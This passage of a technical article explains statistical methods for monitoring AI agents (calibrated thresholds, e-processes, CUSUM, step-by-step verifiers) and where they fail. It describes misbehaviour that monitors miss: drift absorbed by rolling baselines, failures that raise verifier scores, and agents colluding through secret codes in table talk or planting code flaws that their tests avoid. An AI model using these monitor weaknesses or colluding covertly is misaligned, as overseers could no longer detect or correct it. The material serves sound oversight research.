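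The loss of power becomes severe once the calibration set contains more deviating runs than the threshold allows above it. In a large calibration set, if a share $r$ of runs deviate and the monitor's power against that kind of deviation is $\beta$, deviating runs above the threshold make up a share $r\beta$ of the set. The threshold allows at most a share $\alpha$ of runs above it, so $\beta \le \alpha/r$. The next table assumes a normally distributed score and deviations that raise it by 4.

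| Deviating calibration runs | Threshold | Normal runs flagged | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 0.50% | 0.92 |
| 0.3% | 2.82 | 0.24% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 4.01 | 0.003% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 4.67 | almost none | 0.25 |

(In the second row, about an eighth of the deviating calibration runs fall below the threshold, so the monitor flags slightly more than 0.2 per cent of normal runs.) A monitor calibrated on an agent's own unchecked logs thus rarely catches a habit that the agent shows in one run in fifty.

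Deleting the highest-scoring runs without reading them is a bad remedy. If the operator drops the top 0.3 per cent and those runs were all normal, the new threshold will flag 0.8 per cent of normal runs. Bashari and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on six sets of images, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When 3 per cent of the calibration images were outliers, deleting the highest-scoring 3 per cent gave a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent.

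It works much better to have people label the highest-scoring calibration items and remove only the real outliers. With 50 labels, the false-alarm rate in the same experiment was 1.0 per cent, and the method caught 52 per cent more outliers than calibration on the uncleaned set, where a perfectly clean set would have caught 55 per cent more. Labelling 50 randomly chosen items instead was useless, because a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 calibration items.

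Their proof allows at most $\alpha(n+1)$ labels, which is 50 for 10,000 calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.005$. The method probably doesn't need this limit, since larger numbers also worked in their experiments and labelling every run would give a clean set. An operator who can review 50 runs a day can clean the calibration set this way in one day. This removes only the deviations that a reader can recognise, so concealed mistakes may stay in.

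### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed reference set is a collection of checked runs that stays the same until someone replaces it. A rolling baseline consists of recent runs, such as those from the last 30 days, and updates automatically. It adjusts to harmless changes in the work, but also to harmful ones.

Suppose an agent's average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day. The average over the previous 30 days is then about 0.31 standard deviations below today's, so a rolling threshold set to flag 0.5 per cent of runs flags about 1 per cent. That rate is the same after 200 days, when the average score has risen by 4 standard deviations. By then, a fixed threshold would flag 92 per cent of runs.

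Removing flagged runs from the rolling window creates another fault. Each time the window renews, it lacks the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent of normal runs, so the next threshold is lower and flags more normal runs. After ten complete renewals, the monitor flags 5.4 per cent of normal runs. To prevent this, the operator has to put back every flagged run that a reviewer has cleared.

A fixed reference set goes out of date as the work changes in harmless ways. It is still the better default for alarms, with a rolling window as a check. When recent runs no longer resemble the reference set, a person should find out why before anyone changes the threshold.

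### When to recalibrate

The operator should recalibrate after a deliberate change with a known date, such as a new model version, system prompt, tool or type of task. A rise in scores alone is not a sufficient reason, because the monitor is meant to detect such rises. If no known change explains the rise, the operator should keep the old threshold while people investigate.

After a known change, the operator can proceed as follows.

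1. Keep the old reference set and threshold, and collect runs from the changed agent on ordinary tasks under closer supervision. At $\alpha = 0.005$ this takes at least 199 runs, or 598 for 95 per cent confidence in the new limit.
2. Have people read the highest-scoring runs, and also a random sample, since a deviation may score low. They should judge the runs by what the task permitted. A new model that misbehaves from its first day looks perfectly normal beside its own runs.
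3. Count how many of the checked normal runs exceed the old threshold. In 2,000 independent runs it should be about ten, and if the false-alarm rate has not changed, the count will be between 4 and 17 about 97 per cent of the time. Within that range, the old threshold can stay.
4. Outside that range, find which signals have moved and what moved them. Only when the known change accounts for the movement should the checked runs become the new reference set. If the change affected one kind of task, replace only that kind's runs.
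5. Archive the old set, and score each new reference set against the first one as well as the latest. Otherwise a series of small, approved changes can carry the baseline as far as a slow drift would.

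## Keeping the threshold valid while the agent runs

A threshold calibrated on finished runs is valid for checking each new run once, after it has ended. Most operators want to check more often, for example after every step so that they can stop a run early, or from week to week to see whether an agent's behaviour is changing. Each extra check gives normal behaviour another chance to cross the threshold.

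### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose an operator tests every working day whether an agent's average tool-call rate has changed. Each test uses all the data since Monday, with the same amount added every day, and raises an alarm if the standardised average is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, each test has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one by Friday is about 14 per cent. Five tests on separate data would give 23 per cent, but these tests share much of their data, so their false alarms tend to occur together. The chance rises to 25 per cent after 20 equally spaced tests and 37 per cent after 100, and an operator who never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) likens this practice to p-hacking,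 in which researchers keep analysing their data until something looks significant.

An operator who fixes the number of looks in advance can use a stricter cutoff. For five daily looks, a cutoff of 2.41 instead of 1.96 brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5 per cent.

An operator with enough complete normal runs can also easily correct for repeated checks within a run. The operator calculates the score after every step of each calibration run, keeps only the run's highest score, and sets the threshold from these maximums. A new run crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its highest score is above it, so the conformal rule for a single score covers any number of checks, even if runs differ in length.

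That remedy fails for an agent the operator wants to monitor indefinitely. To calibrate the highest score in a year of monitoring at $\alpha = 0.01$, the operator would need at least 99 year-long records of normal behaviour.

### Evidence that one can check at any time

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against the baseline, like the wealth in the monitor of Kurečka and colleagues. It is never negative, and its expected value under the baseline is at most 1 whenever monitoring stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the evidence so far.

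The threshold for an e-process $E_t$ is $1/\alpha$, by Ville's inequality (1939), which extends the Markov bound on a single likelihood ratio to any number of checks. Suppose the operator stops at the first run where $E_t \ge 1/\alpha$, or at run $T$ if that comes first. For a normal agent, the expected value of $E_t$ at the stopping point is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of an alarm by run $T$ is at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $T$, so the probability that a normal agent ever raises an alarm is also at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 100.

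The simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio that is multiplied by one factor after each run. Suppose an agent requests a forbidden file in 5 per cent of its normal runs, and the operator suspects the rate has risen to 30 per cent. A run with such a request multiplies the evidence by $0.30/0.05 = 6$, and a run without one multiplies it by $0.70/0.95 = 0.737$. For a normal agent, the average factor is $0.05 \times 6 + 0.95 \times 0.737 = 1$, so the expected evidence stays at its starting value of 1. If the normal rate is below 5 per cent, the average factor is below 1 and the guarantee still holds.

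The runs don't have to be independent, but in normal operation the probability of a request, given everything that has happened before, must never exceed 5 per cent. A broken permission setting could violate this condition by causing requests in several consecutive runs. Three such requests would raise the evidence from 1 to 216 and trigger an alarm. An operator who expects such clusters should count each cluster as one event.

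Checking after every run is not necessarily slower than waiting to do a single test. To detect a rise in the rate from 5 to 10 per cent with probability 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.01$, a single test needs about 400 runs. An e-process tuned to a rate of 10 per cent reaches 100 after roughly 220 runs on average, although an unlucky sequence can take much longer.

### Tuning the monitor to the wrong rate

The last figure assumes the operator tuned the e-process to the right rate. A monitor tuned to 30 per cent may never detect an agent whose rate is 10 per cent.

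The logarithm of the evidence is a sum with one term per run, so in the long run it rises or falls according to the average term. If the true rate of requests is $r$, that average is

$$g(r) = r \ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} + (1-r)\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} = 1.792\,r - 0.305\,(1-r).$$

The expected change in log evidence is zero at $r = 0.305/2.097 = 0.146$. At any steady rate below about 14.6 per cent, the evidence therefore drifts down towards zero, even if the agent is misbehaving two or three times as often as normal.

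At a rate of 10 per cent, $g$ is −0.096, and the evidence typically shrinks by about 9 per cent per run. An early cluster of requests could still push it past 100, but this is unlikely. At this rate, each run multiplies the evidence raised to the power 0.389 by a factor that averages exactly 1, so Ville's inequality applies to that quantity. The evidence reaches 100 when that quantity reaches $100^{0.389} \approx 6$, and the chance of this ever happening is at most one in six. An agent that escapes detection early on will probably never be caught, because further runs tend to shrink the evidence.

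At a rate of 10 per cent the average factor is 1.26, so the expected evidence grows without limit. This is misleading because nearly all of that expected value comes from a few extremely rare histories with enormous values. An operator comparing monitors should therefore calculate the expected logarithm, which describes the typical history.

### Averaging over many rates

An operator who doesn't know the rate can run one e-process for each of several rates and average them, as with the mixture score for a single decision. Each e-process has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too. The average is therefore also an e-process, and the threshold of 100 stays valid.

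Suppose the grid has 20 equally weighted rates, from 6 to 44 per cent in steps of 2 percentage points. The average is at least one twentieth of its largest component, so the alarm goes off by the time the best component reaches 2,000, compared with 100 if the operator had known which component to use. When there is a real deviation, the evidence grows exponentially, so the wait depends on the logarithm of the required evidence. That logarithm rises only from 4.6 to 7.6, which makes the wait at most about 65 per cent longer.

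The following table gives the approximate number of runs until an alarm at $\alpha = 0.01$, ignoring the amount by which the last run overshoots the threshold. The grid column counts only the best component, and including its neighbours would shorten the wait somewhat.

| Steady rate of requests | Tuned to 30% | Tuned to 10% | Average over 20 rates | Tuned to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
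| 7% | may never alarm | may never alarm | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| 10% | may never alarm | 220 | 370 | 220 |
| 20% | 40 | 48 | 54 | 33 |
| 30% | 14 | 27 | 23 | 14 |

A monitor tuned to a low rate is a reasonable substitute for the mixture. Tuned to 10 per cent, it takes twice as long as necessary to detect a rate of 30 per cent, but it accumulates evidence at every rate above 7.2 per cent. If the operator can tune for only one rate, it should be near the lowest that matters.

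The operator has to multiply the factors for each rate over all the runs and then average the 20 products. If the operator instead averages the 20 factors after each run and multiplies the averages, the result is exactly the monitor tuned to 25 per cent, the mean of the grid. That monitor makes no progress against any rate below 12.8 per cent.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a monitor tuned to one alternative can let excess violations grow in proportion to running time. It also proves that a mixture monitor that permanently withdraws access when it raises an alarm limits them to roughly the square root of running time. In a trial with language-model agents, Singh reports fewer violations under live mixture monitoring.

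A mixture that includes small deviations is also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If the normal rate is 6 per cent but the operator has set it at 5, the component tuned to 6 per cent will reach 2,000 after about 7,700 runs, or five months at 50 runs a day. The alarm would correctly indicate that the rate isn't 5 per cent, but nothing would be wrong with the agent. To avoid this, the operator can calculate the factors from the highest rate that still counts as normal, which is a simple case of monitoring against a set of baseline models. The margin is then the gap between that rate and the lowest rate on the grid.

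### Changes that come after a long normal period

An e-process that starts on the day of deployment tests whether the agent has behaved normally ever since. It is much less suited to an agent that behaves well for months and then changes, because the evidence against normal behaviour falls during those months and has to recover before it can reach the threshold.

In the example, each normal run lowers the logarithm of the evidence by 0.20 on average. If the rate of requests jumps to 30 per cent after 1,000 normal runs, the monitor tuned to 30 per cent needs about 630 further runs to raise an alarm, compared with 14 if the jump comes at the start. The mixture over 20 rates needs about 120 further runs, because its components for low rates lose little evidence during the normal period.

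Change detection solves this problem by discarding evidence in favour of the baseline. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. If $L_t$ is the factor for run $t$, the score is

$$C_t = \max(1, C_{t-1}) \times L_t,$$

and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Whenever the score drops below 1, it starts again from 1. A thousand normal runs therefore leave it no worse off than one.

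A CUSUM that runs long enough is certain to raise a false alarm, so no threshold can keep the probability of ever raising one at 1 per cent. Operators instead measure the average time between false alarms. Between two restarts, the score is a likelihood ratio that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it reaches $h$ with probability at most $1/h$. A false alarm therefore takes at least $h$ of these stretches on average. Each stretch lasts at least one run, so a threshold of $h$ guarantees an average of at least $h$ normal runs between false alarms.

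Suppose an operator has 200 agents that each complete 50 runs a day, and gives each agent its own CUSUM with $h = 10{,}000$. Each agent raises a false alarm at most once in 200 days on average, so reviewers see at most about one false alarm a day across all 200. If the rate of requests in one agent jumps to 30 per cent, its CUSUM raises an alarm after about 28 runs, no matter how long the agent has been running. If the operator used e-processes at $\alpha = 0.01$ instead, at most two of the 200 agents on average would ever raise a false alarm, but a change late in an agent's deployment could take weeks to detect.

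Reviewers can handle only a limited number of alarms per day, so the CUSUM, which limits how often false alarms occur, suits routine monitoring better. An e-process is preferable when a false alarm would have serious consequences and the operator wants to test the whole period since a known date, such as the installation of a new model version. An operator can also restart an e-process every week. With $\alpha = 0.01$, each agent then has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, which again limits the frequency of false alarms rather than their total.

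Tuning also matters for a CUSUM, although a wrong choice delays detection rather than preventing it. With $h = 10{,}000$, a CUSUM tuned to 30 per cent takes roughly 1,300 runs to detect a steady rate of 10 per cent, because it raises an alarm only when requests happen to cluster. One tuned to 10 per cent takes about 450.

### Betting against a group of agents

So far the operator has had to specify how often something happens in normal operation. Gauthier and colleagues developed a test that uses a condition on incentives instead. It applies to several agents that interact repeatedly, each choosing from a fixed list of actions and receiving a payoff between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its average payoff by switching to another action while the others kept their strategies.

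For every agent and every action on its list, the monitor compares the payoff $u$ that the agent received in a round with the payoff $u'$ that the action would have brought. The difference $X = u - u'$ lies between −1 and 1. In equilibrium its average is at least zero, since otherwise the agent would do better by switching. The monitor bets on the opposite by multiplying its evidence by

$$1 - \lambda X$$

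after every round, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. In equilibrium the average factor is at most 1, so the product is an e-process. It grows when an agent regularly passes up a better action.

If the agent could gain at least $\eta$ per round by switching, the best bet is $\lambda = \eta$. The slowest growth occurs when $X$ is always either −1 or 1, with probabilities $(1+\eta)/2$ and $(1-\eta)/2$. The expected logarithm of the factor is then

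$$\frac{1+\eta}{2}\ln(1+\lambda) + \frac{1-\eta}{2}\ln(1-\lambda),$$

which is highest at $\lambda = \eta$. Overbetting is as harmful here as tuning to too high a rate was with file requests. If $\eta = 0.1$, a bet of 0.1 makes the evidence grow by 0.5 per cent a round, a bet of 0.2 makes almost exactly no progress, and a bet of 0.3 loses 1.6 per cent a round.

Because the operator doesn't know $\eta$, the paper averages the products over all values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with equal weight. It computes one such mixture for each action of each agent. Setting the threshold for each mixture to the total number of actions divided by $\alpha$ keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below $\alpha$. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 in total, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is $50/0.05 = 1{,}000$.

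Gauthier and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average number of rounds until the mixture for a profitable switch reaches a threshold $b$:

$$\frac{12\left(\ln b + \ln(4/\eta) + \ln(3/2)\right)}{\eta^2}.$$

With $b = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 13,200 rounds for $\eta = 0.1$ and about 1,300 for $\eta = 0.3$. Ten times as many actions would add only about 2,800 rounds to the first figure, so the size of the deviation matters far more than the number of actions. The test needs a margin because the bound grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches zero. The bound is also loose, since an operator who knew that $\eta$ was 0.1 and always bet 0.1 would need at most about 1,400 rounds on average, by the growth rate above.

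A less strict version of the test lowers the threshold when several mixtures rise together. It raises an alarm if two mixtures each reach half the evidence that one alone would need, or if ten each reach a tenth. This limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged actions. If no agent has a profitable switch, every finding is false, so the probability of an alarm is still at most $\alpha$.

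The paper compares both versions in a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, using a fixed bet of 0.05 and $\alpha = 0.2$. Fifteen players chose evenly among the three moves, and the other five played rock 60 per cent of the time. The strict version needed 2,025 rounds on average and the less strict one 1,248. These averages fell to 1,438 and 802 when the first 50 rounds were used to select the ten most suspicious of the 60 actions and only those were tested on the later rounds.

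Most of the alarms in that experiment were for the 15 players who chose evenly among rock, paper and scissors. The test measures missed gains, and these players would have gained by switching to paper because the population played so much rock. An operator who assumed that the flagged players were misbehaving would therefore have investigated the wrong agents.

The test also requires the payoff of every action an agent didn't take, which few operators of language-model agents could calculate, except perhaps in simple settings such as auctions. The proofs assume that rounds are independent and that the agents' strategies stay fixed.

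### A deviation of known form and unknown size

Checking an equilibrium directly is computationally intractable for agents whose situation changes as they act. Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether an agent follows a stated policy, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. After each action, the test multiplies the evidence by the action's probability under a suspected alternative policy divided by its probability under the stated one. With $n$ agents, each agent's threshold is $n/\alpha$.

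They tested this on a simulated chase with three predators and one prey on a 10 by 10 grid. Under the baseline, a predator picked one of five actions (four moves, or staying put) with equal probability. One predator's policy mixed this random walk with a chasing rule that gave moves towards the prey ten times the weight of neutral ones, and moves away from it a tenth. The chasing rule's share of the mixture ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. The monitor averaged the likelihood ratios for shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with an alarm threshold of 20, corresponding to $\alpha = 0.05$.

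The average detection time was inversely proportional to the square of the weight on chasing, so halving the weight quadrupled the time. Theory predicts the same relationship even for a monitor that knows the weight. In a typical position, where two of the five actions bring the predator closer, such a monitor would need about 14 actions at a weight of 0.6 and about 500 at a weight of 0.1.

At the start of one chase shown in the paper, with a weight of 0.6, the evidence reached 30 after eight actions, then fell to 8 when the predator made a single move away from the prey. Ville's inequality covers the first crossing of the threshold, so the alarm remains valid after the drop. An operator who checked only every ten actions would have missed the crossing.

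The experiment shows that a mixture can handle a deviation of unknown size, but the form of the deviation was built into the monitor. If the predator had fled from the prey, every move would have counted as evidence of normal behaviour. To detect fleeing too, the operator would have had to include it in the mixture.

In another of the paper's experiments, a small football game, the computed equilibrium gave some moves a probability of exactly zero. A single such move would have made the likelihood ratio infinite and raised an immediate alarm, so Gauthier and colleagues gave every move a probability of at least 1 per cent. A baseline estimated from an agent's logs has the same problem if it assigns zero probability to tools the agent has not yet used.

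### Watching a run step by step

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to single runs of language-model agents. After each step, a verifier model gives a score estimating how likely the run is to succeed. The monitor tests whether the sequence of scores looks more like those of failed runs or successful ones.

The evidence after step $t$ is the likelihood ratio between the two kinds of run, given all the scores up to that step. Since nobody knows these probabilities, E-valuator learns them from labelled runs. For each step it trains a classifier to estimate the probability $g$ that the run will succeed, and calculates

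$$M_t = \frac{1-g}{g} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of successful runs in the training data. If 80 per cent of those runs succeeded and the classifier gives a new run only a 50 per cent chance, the evidence of failure is $1 \times 0.8/0.2 = 4$.

If the ratio were exact, the threshold could be $1/\alpha$. An estimated ratio may have an expected value above 1 in successful runs, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from separate successful runs. It takes the highest evidence that each run reached at any step and uses the binomial rule to choose a strict enough calibration score. With Sadhuka and colleagues' split of error probabilities, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.005 would require at least 1,686 successful runs just to set the threshold.

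The E-valuator paper tested the method on six sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model, and repeated each experiment on 50 random splits of the data. The method stayed within its false-alarm limit on all six sets. These are the results for one set, HotpotQA, at $\alpha = 0.4$.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False-alarm rate | Power |
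|---|---|---|
| Verifier's success probability falls below $\alpha$ | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| E-valuator (estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold) | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The calibrated verifier raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, while E-valuator raised three quarters, so the last two rows are not a fair comparison of power. Some of the gap in power probably comes from this difference. The false-alarm limit of 40 per cent is also far above what reviewers of agent runs could handle.

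E-valuator also detected failures sooner. On a set of mathematics problems at $\alpha = 0.3$, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. By stopping runs that looked likely to fail, it kept 86 per cent of the original accuracy while using 84 per cent of the tokens.

A later comparison was less favourable to E-valuator. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested it against a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrated the threshold on labelled safe outputs to keep the false-alarm rate within its limit, either on average or with high probability. The on-average version is essentially the conformal rule applied to the lowest score in each output.

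On mathematics problems, they monitored the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 per cent correctly, and of a small Mistral model, which solved 26 per cent. With high-probability calibration, the simple monitor had about the same power as E-valuator and flagged wrong answers much earlier, after about half their steps. A version of E-valuator with the threshold $1/\alpha$ exceeded false-alarm limits of 5 and 10 per cent on the Mistral answers. Limits in this range matter most to operators. The result confirms that an estimated ratio needs a calibrated threshold.

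The difference in speed is hard to interpret, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases, which may show signs of failure only near the end, will look slower even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

The two papers also disagree about power, although the simple monitor with high-probability calibration is nearly the same method as the calibrated verifier in the table. Differences in verifier quality may explain much of the disagreement. The first paper's verifiers separated success from failure rather poorly, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, so combining evidence from several steps could help more. The second paper's tests on harmful outputs fit this explanation. On one set of outputs, with a verifier trained for that task, the simple monitor had the highest power, close to 1. On conversations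 in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, with a general-purpose safety classifier as the verifier, E-valuator had the highest power, but no monitor reached 0.8.

Changing the signal had a larger effect than changing the statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier for the Mistral answers with the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no effort to record. At a false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent, power then fell from over 0.9 to around 0.5 for all four monitors. An operator with limited time should therefore improve the signal before replacing a simple threshold with an e-process.

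### Failures that are missing from the training data

E-valuator's threshold depends only on successful runs, so its false-alarm guarantee holds whatever form a failure takes. Its power to detect failures does depend on their form, because the classifiers learn to recognise failure from labelled examples, and the likelihood ratio is the best possible evidence only against failures that resemble those examples. Sadhuka and colleagues did not test E-valuator on kinds of failure absent from the calibration data.

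In a simple model, the verifier's standardised scores are independent from step to step, with an average of 0 in successful runs and −1 in the failed runs used for training. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then rises by 0.5 per step in a familiar failure, and the ratio reaches 100 after about nine steps. If a new kind of failure lowers the average score by only 0.3, the logarithm falls by 0.2 per step. If the new failure raises the average by 0.5, perhaps because the agent is inventing tidy results, the logarithm falls by 1 per step. That is twice as fast as in a successful run, so the monitor would be less likely to flag the failing agent than a successful one.

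Another problem is that E-valuator defines a successful run as one with a correct final answer. If an agent uploads a confidential file on its way to the correct answer, its run still counts as a success and goes into the data that define normal behaviour. An operator who wants to catch such conduct has to label runs by what the agent did as well as by the result.

Schirmer and colleagues' simple monitor doesn't learn a ratio from failures, but it depends on a verifier trained or instructed to recognise certain faults. They also show how to calibrate the threshold to guarantee a detection rate instead of limiting the false-alarm rate. That guarantee requires labelled unsafe outputs and assumes that future ones come from the same distribution, so it doesn't extend to new kinds of failure.

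An operator with some labelled failures can use them without relying on them completely, by averaging the learned ratio with a broad mixture and giving each half the weight. In the model above, the mixture might cover ten possible shifts in the average score, some up and some down. A familiar kind of failure would then take one or two steps longer to detect, because the learned ratio has to reach 200 instead of 100. The failure that raises the average by 0.5 would become detectable, but only after about 60 steps. Since the learned ratio is an estimate, the operator should set the threshold from the highest values the combined score reaches in normal runs, rather than use $1/\alpha$.

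Many runs end before 60 steps. In these cases, the operator can carry the broad mixture's evidence over from one run of an agent to the next, as in the file-request example. This helps if the agent keeps misbehaving in the same way. If it misbehaves in only one short run, the operator needs a signal that reacts more strongly to the misbehaviour.

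## Checking the threshold against deviations it was not built for

An operator can get some idea of how well a monitor will detect unfamiliar misbehaviour by building it without examples of one known kind, then testing it on that kind. If the monitor still catches unauthorised uploads when none were used to build it, there is some reason to hope that it will also catch misbehaviour nobody has thought of. This evidence is indirect, because somebody had already thought of uploads. Testing on new examples of the failures used to build the monitor provides no such evidence.

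### Holding out whole types

The check has five steps.

1. Freeze the score and the threshold before looking at any test run, and do not adjust either in response to the results.
2. Test on whole types of deviation that played no part in building the monitor. If there are only a few types, leave out each in turn, rebuild the score by the same recipe, and reset the threshold on normal runs to the same false-alarm rate.
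3. Report the share of runs caught for each type separately, with an interval, next to the false-alarm rate on fresh normal runs.
4. Report the worst type as well as the average.
5. Repeat the test in a new environment, with other tasks, tools or prompts, and keep the old threshold.

Two types of deviation that change the signals in the same way count as one when choosing what to hold out. For example, holding out uploads to GitHub while training on uploads to Slack would test very little.

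The ten-signal example shows how much difference the second step can make. One monitor in that example split the false alarms equally among three detectors: the largest absolute signal for the concentrated deviation, the absolute sum for the diffuse one and the sum of squares for the mixed one. To hold out a type, the operator removes its detector and divides the 1 per cent false-alarm rate between the other two. The table shows roughly how many of 100 test runs of each type would be caught on average.

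| Type of deviation | Caught with its own detector | Caught without it | 95% interval without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 66 | 49 | 39–59% |
| Diffuse | 86 | 49 | 39–59% |
| Mixed | 45 | 13 | 8–21% |
| Average | 66 | 37 | 32–43% |

Holding out random runs instead of whole types would reproduce the first column of results, because all three detectors would still be in place. The operator would then expect to catch 66 per cent of deviations, but the monitor catches 37 per cent of an unfamiliar type on average and 13 per cent at worst. The average also depends on which types the operator lists. Splitting the diffuse deviation into ten slightly different types would raise the average to about 46 per cent without any change in the monitor.

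The operator also needs to check the false-alarm rate at the same time, on normal runs that were not used to set the threshold. If 12 of 1,000 such runs raise an alarm, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is 0.7 to 2.1 per cent, which includes the intended 1 per cent. A detection rate means little without this check, because a monitor that flagged every run would also detect every deviation.

### What zero misses can show

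Suppose the monitor catches all $n$ test runs of some type. If its true miss rate were $m$, the probability of this result would be $(1-m)^n$. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector misses nothing in $n$ runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 runs without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, and after 100 runs about 3 per cent. To claim a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, an operator needs about 300 runs without a miss.

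The formula assumes independent runs. If the 100 runs are ten repetitions of each of ten scenarios, and repetitions of a scenario nearly always have the same result, then $n$ is closer to ten and the miss rate could be about 26 per cent.

The bound also covers only the type that the operator tested, in the form the test produced. Counting types instead of runs does not give a useful bound for other types. Suppose the monitor reliably catches five held-out types. Even if those five were a random draw from everything that could go wrong, the formula would allow the monitor to miss up to 45 per cent of all types. They are not a random draw, because somebody has already noticed or imagined them. More test runs narrow the intervals for the listed types but give no bound for unlisted ones.

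### How a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Many papers on monitors report AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly change how a fixed threshold performs.

Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 in normal runs and 3 in deviating ones. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to get a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and later moves the monitor to an environment where all scores are lower or higher.

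| Environment | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 1.0% | 0.75 |
| All scores lower by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 0.37 |
| All scores higher by 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 0.95 |

A downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor loses half its power while reviewers notice only that false alarms have almost stopped.

Even without a shift, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 catches only 37 per cent of misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, if the scores for normal behaviour and for misbehaviour are both normally distributed with equal spread.

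### Collusion among agents

The most direct test of these ideas on language-model agents concerns secret collusion, where some agents in a group coordinate against the operator's wishes. The operator doesn't know which agents are colluding, if any, so the alternative hypothesis is composite. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a statistical framework for this problem, HELIOS, and a benchmark, NARCBench.

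CORE, the training part of NARCBench, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents debates and then votes between two options. In the collusion version of each scenario, two of the agents receive a secret instruction to push for one option and a private channel in which to plan. Rose and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the colluders' internal activations from those of honest agents, which gives every agent a score. They then tried five ways of getting a single score for the whole group.

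- Peak Suspicion takes the highest of the four scores.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier trained on the variance, range, average and Deception Split of the four scores.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of their scores and trains a classifier on their full activations.
- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, on average over all pairs.

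Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are generalised likelihood ratios if the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed. Peak Suspicion corresponds to a rise in one agent's score, and Deception Split to an equal rise in exactly two agents' scores. The other three are heuristics.

Rose and colleagues tested everything on two new environments without retraining. TRANSFER contains six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. STEGO is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and passes the count to a partner in innocent-looking table talk, using a code they agreed in private. Claude models that read only the transcripts could not separate colluding from honest games unless they had seen examples of such codes. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

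The table gives the AUROC for four open-weight models, with the TRANSFER figure first and the STEGO figure second.

| Group statistic | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
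| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

On the card game, the best statistic for each model reaches 0.99 to 1.00, which is impressive for a task at which readers of the transcript fail. An operator could not count on that figure, because it comes from choosing the best statistic after seeing the results. Deception Split, the best statistic for Qwen3 on TRANSFER, scores 0.40 for GPT-OSS on the card game, which is worse than guessing. Activation Alignment is nearly perfect on the card game for three of the models but no better than chance for Qwen3 on TRANSFER. An operator choosing a single statistic by its worst figure in the table would pick the Asymmetry Probe, whose lowest is 0.64.

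Averages over tasks hide similar failures. Peak Suspicion's 0.84 for Qwen3 on TRANSFER combines a perfect 1.00 on code review with 0.32 on a software pipeline in which one agent plants a flaw and another writes tests that avoid it. At 0.32, colluding groups usually look more honest than honest ones. (Each kind of task had at most six colluding and six honest runs per model, so the separate figures are rough.)

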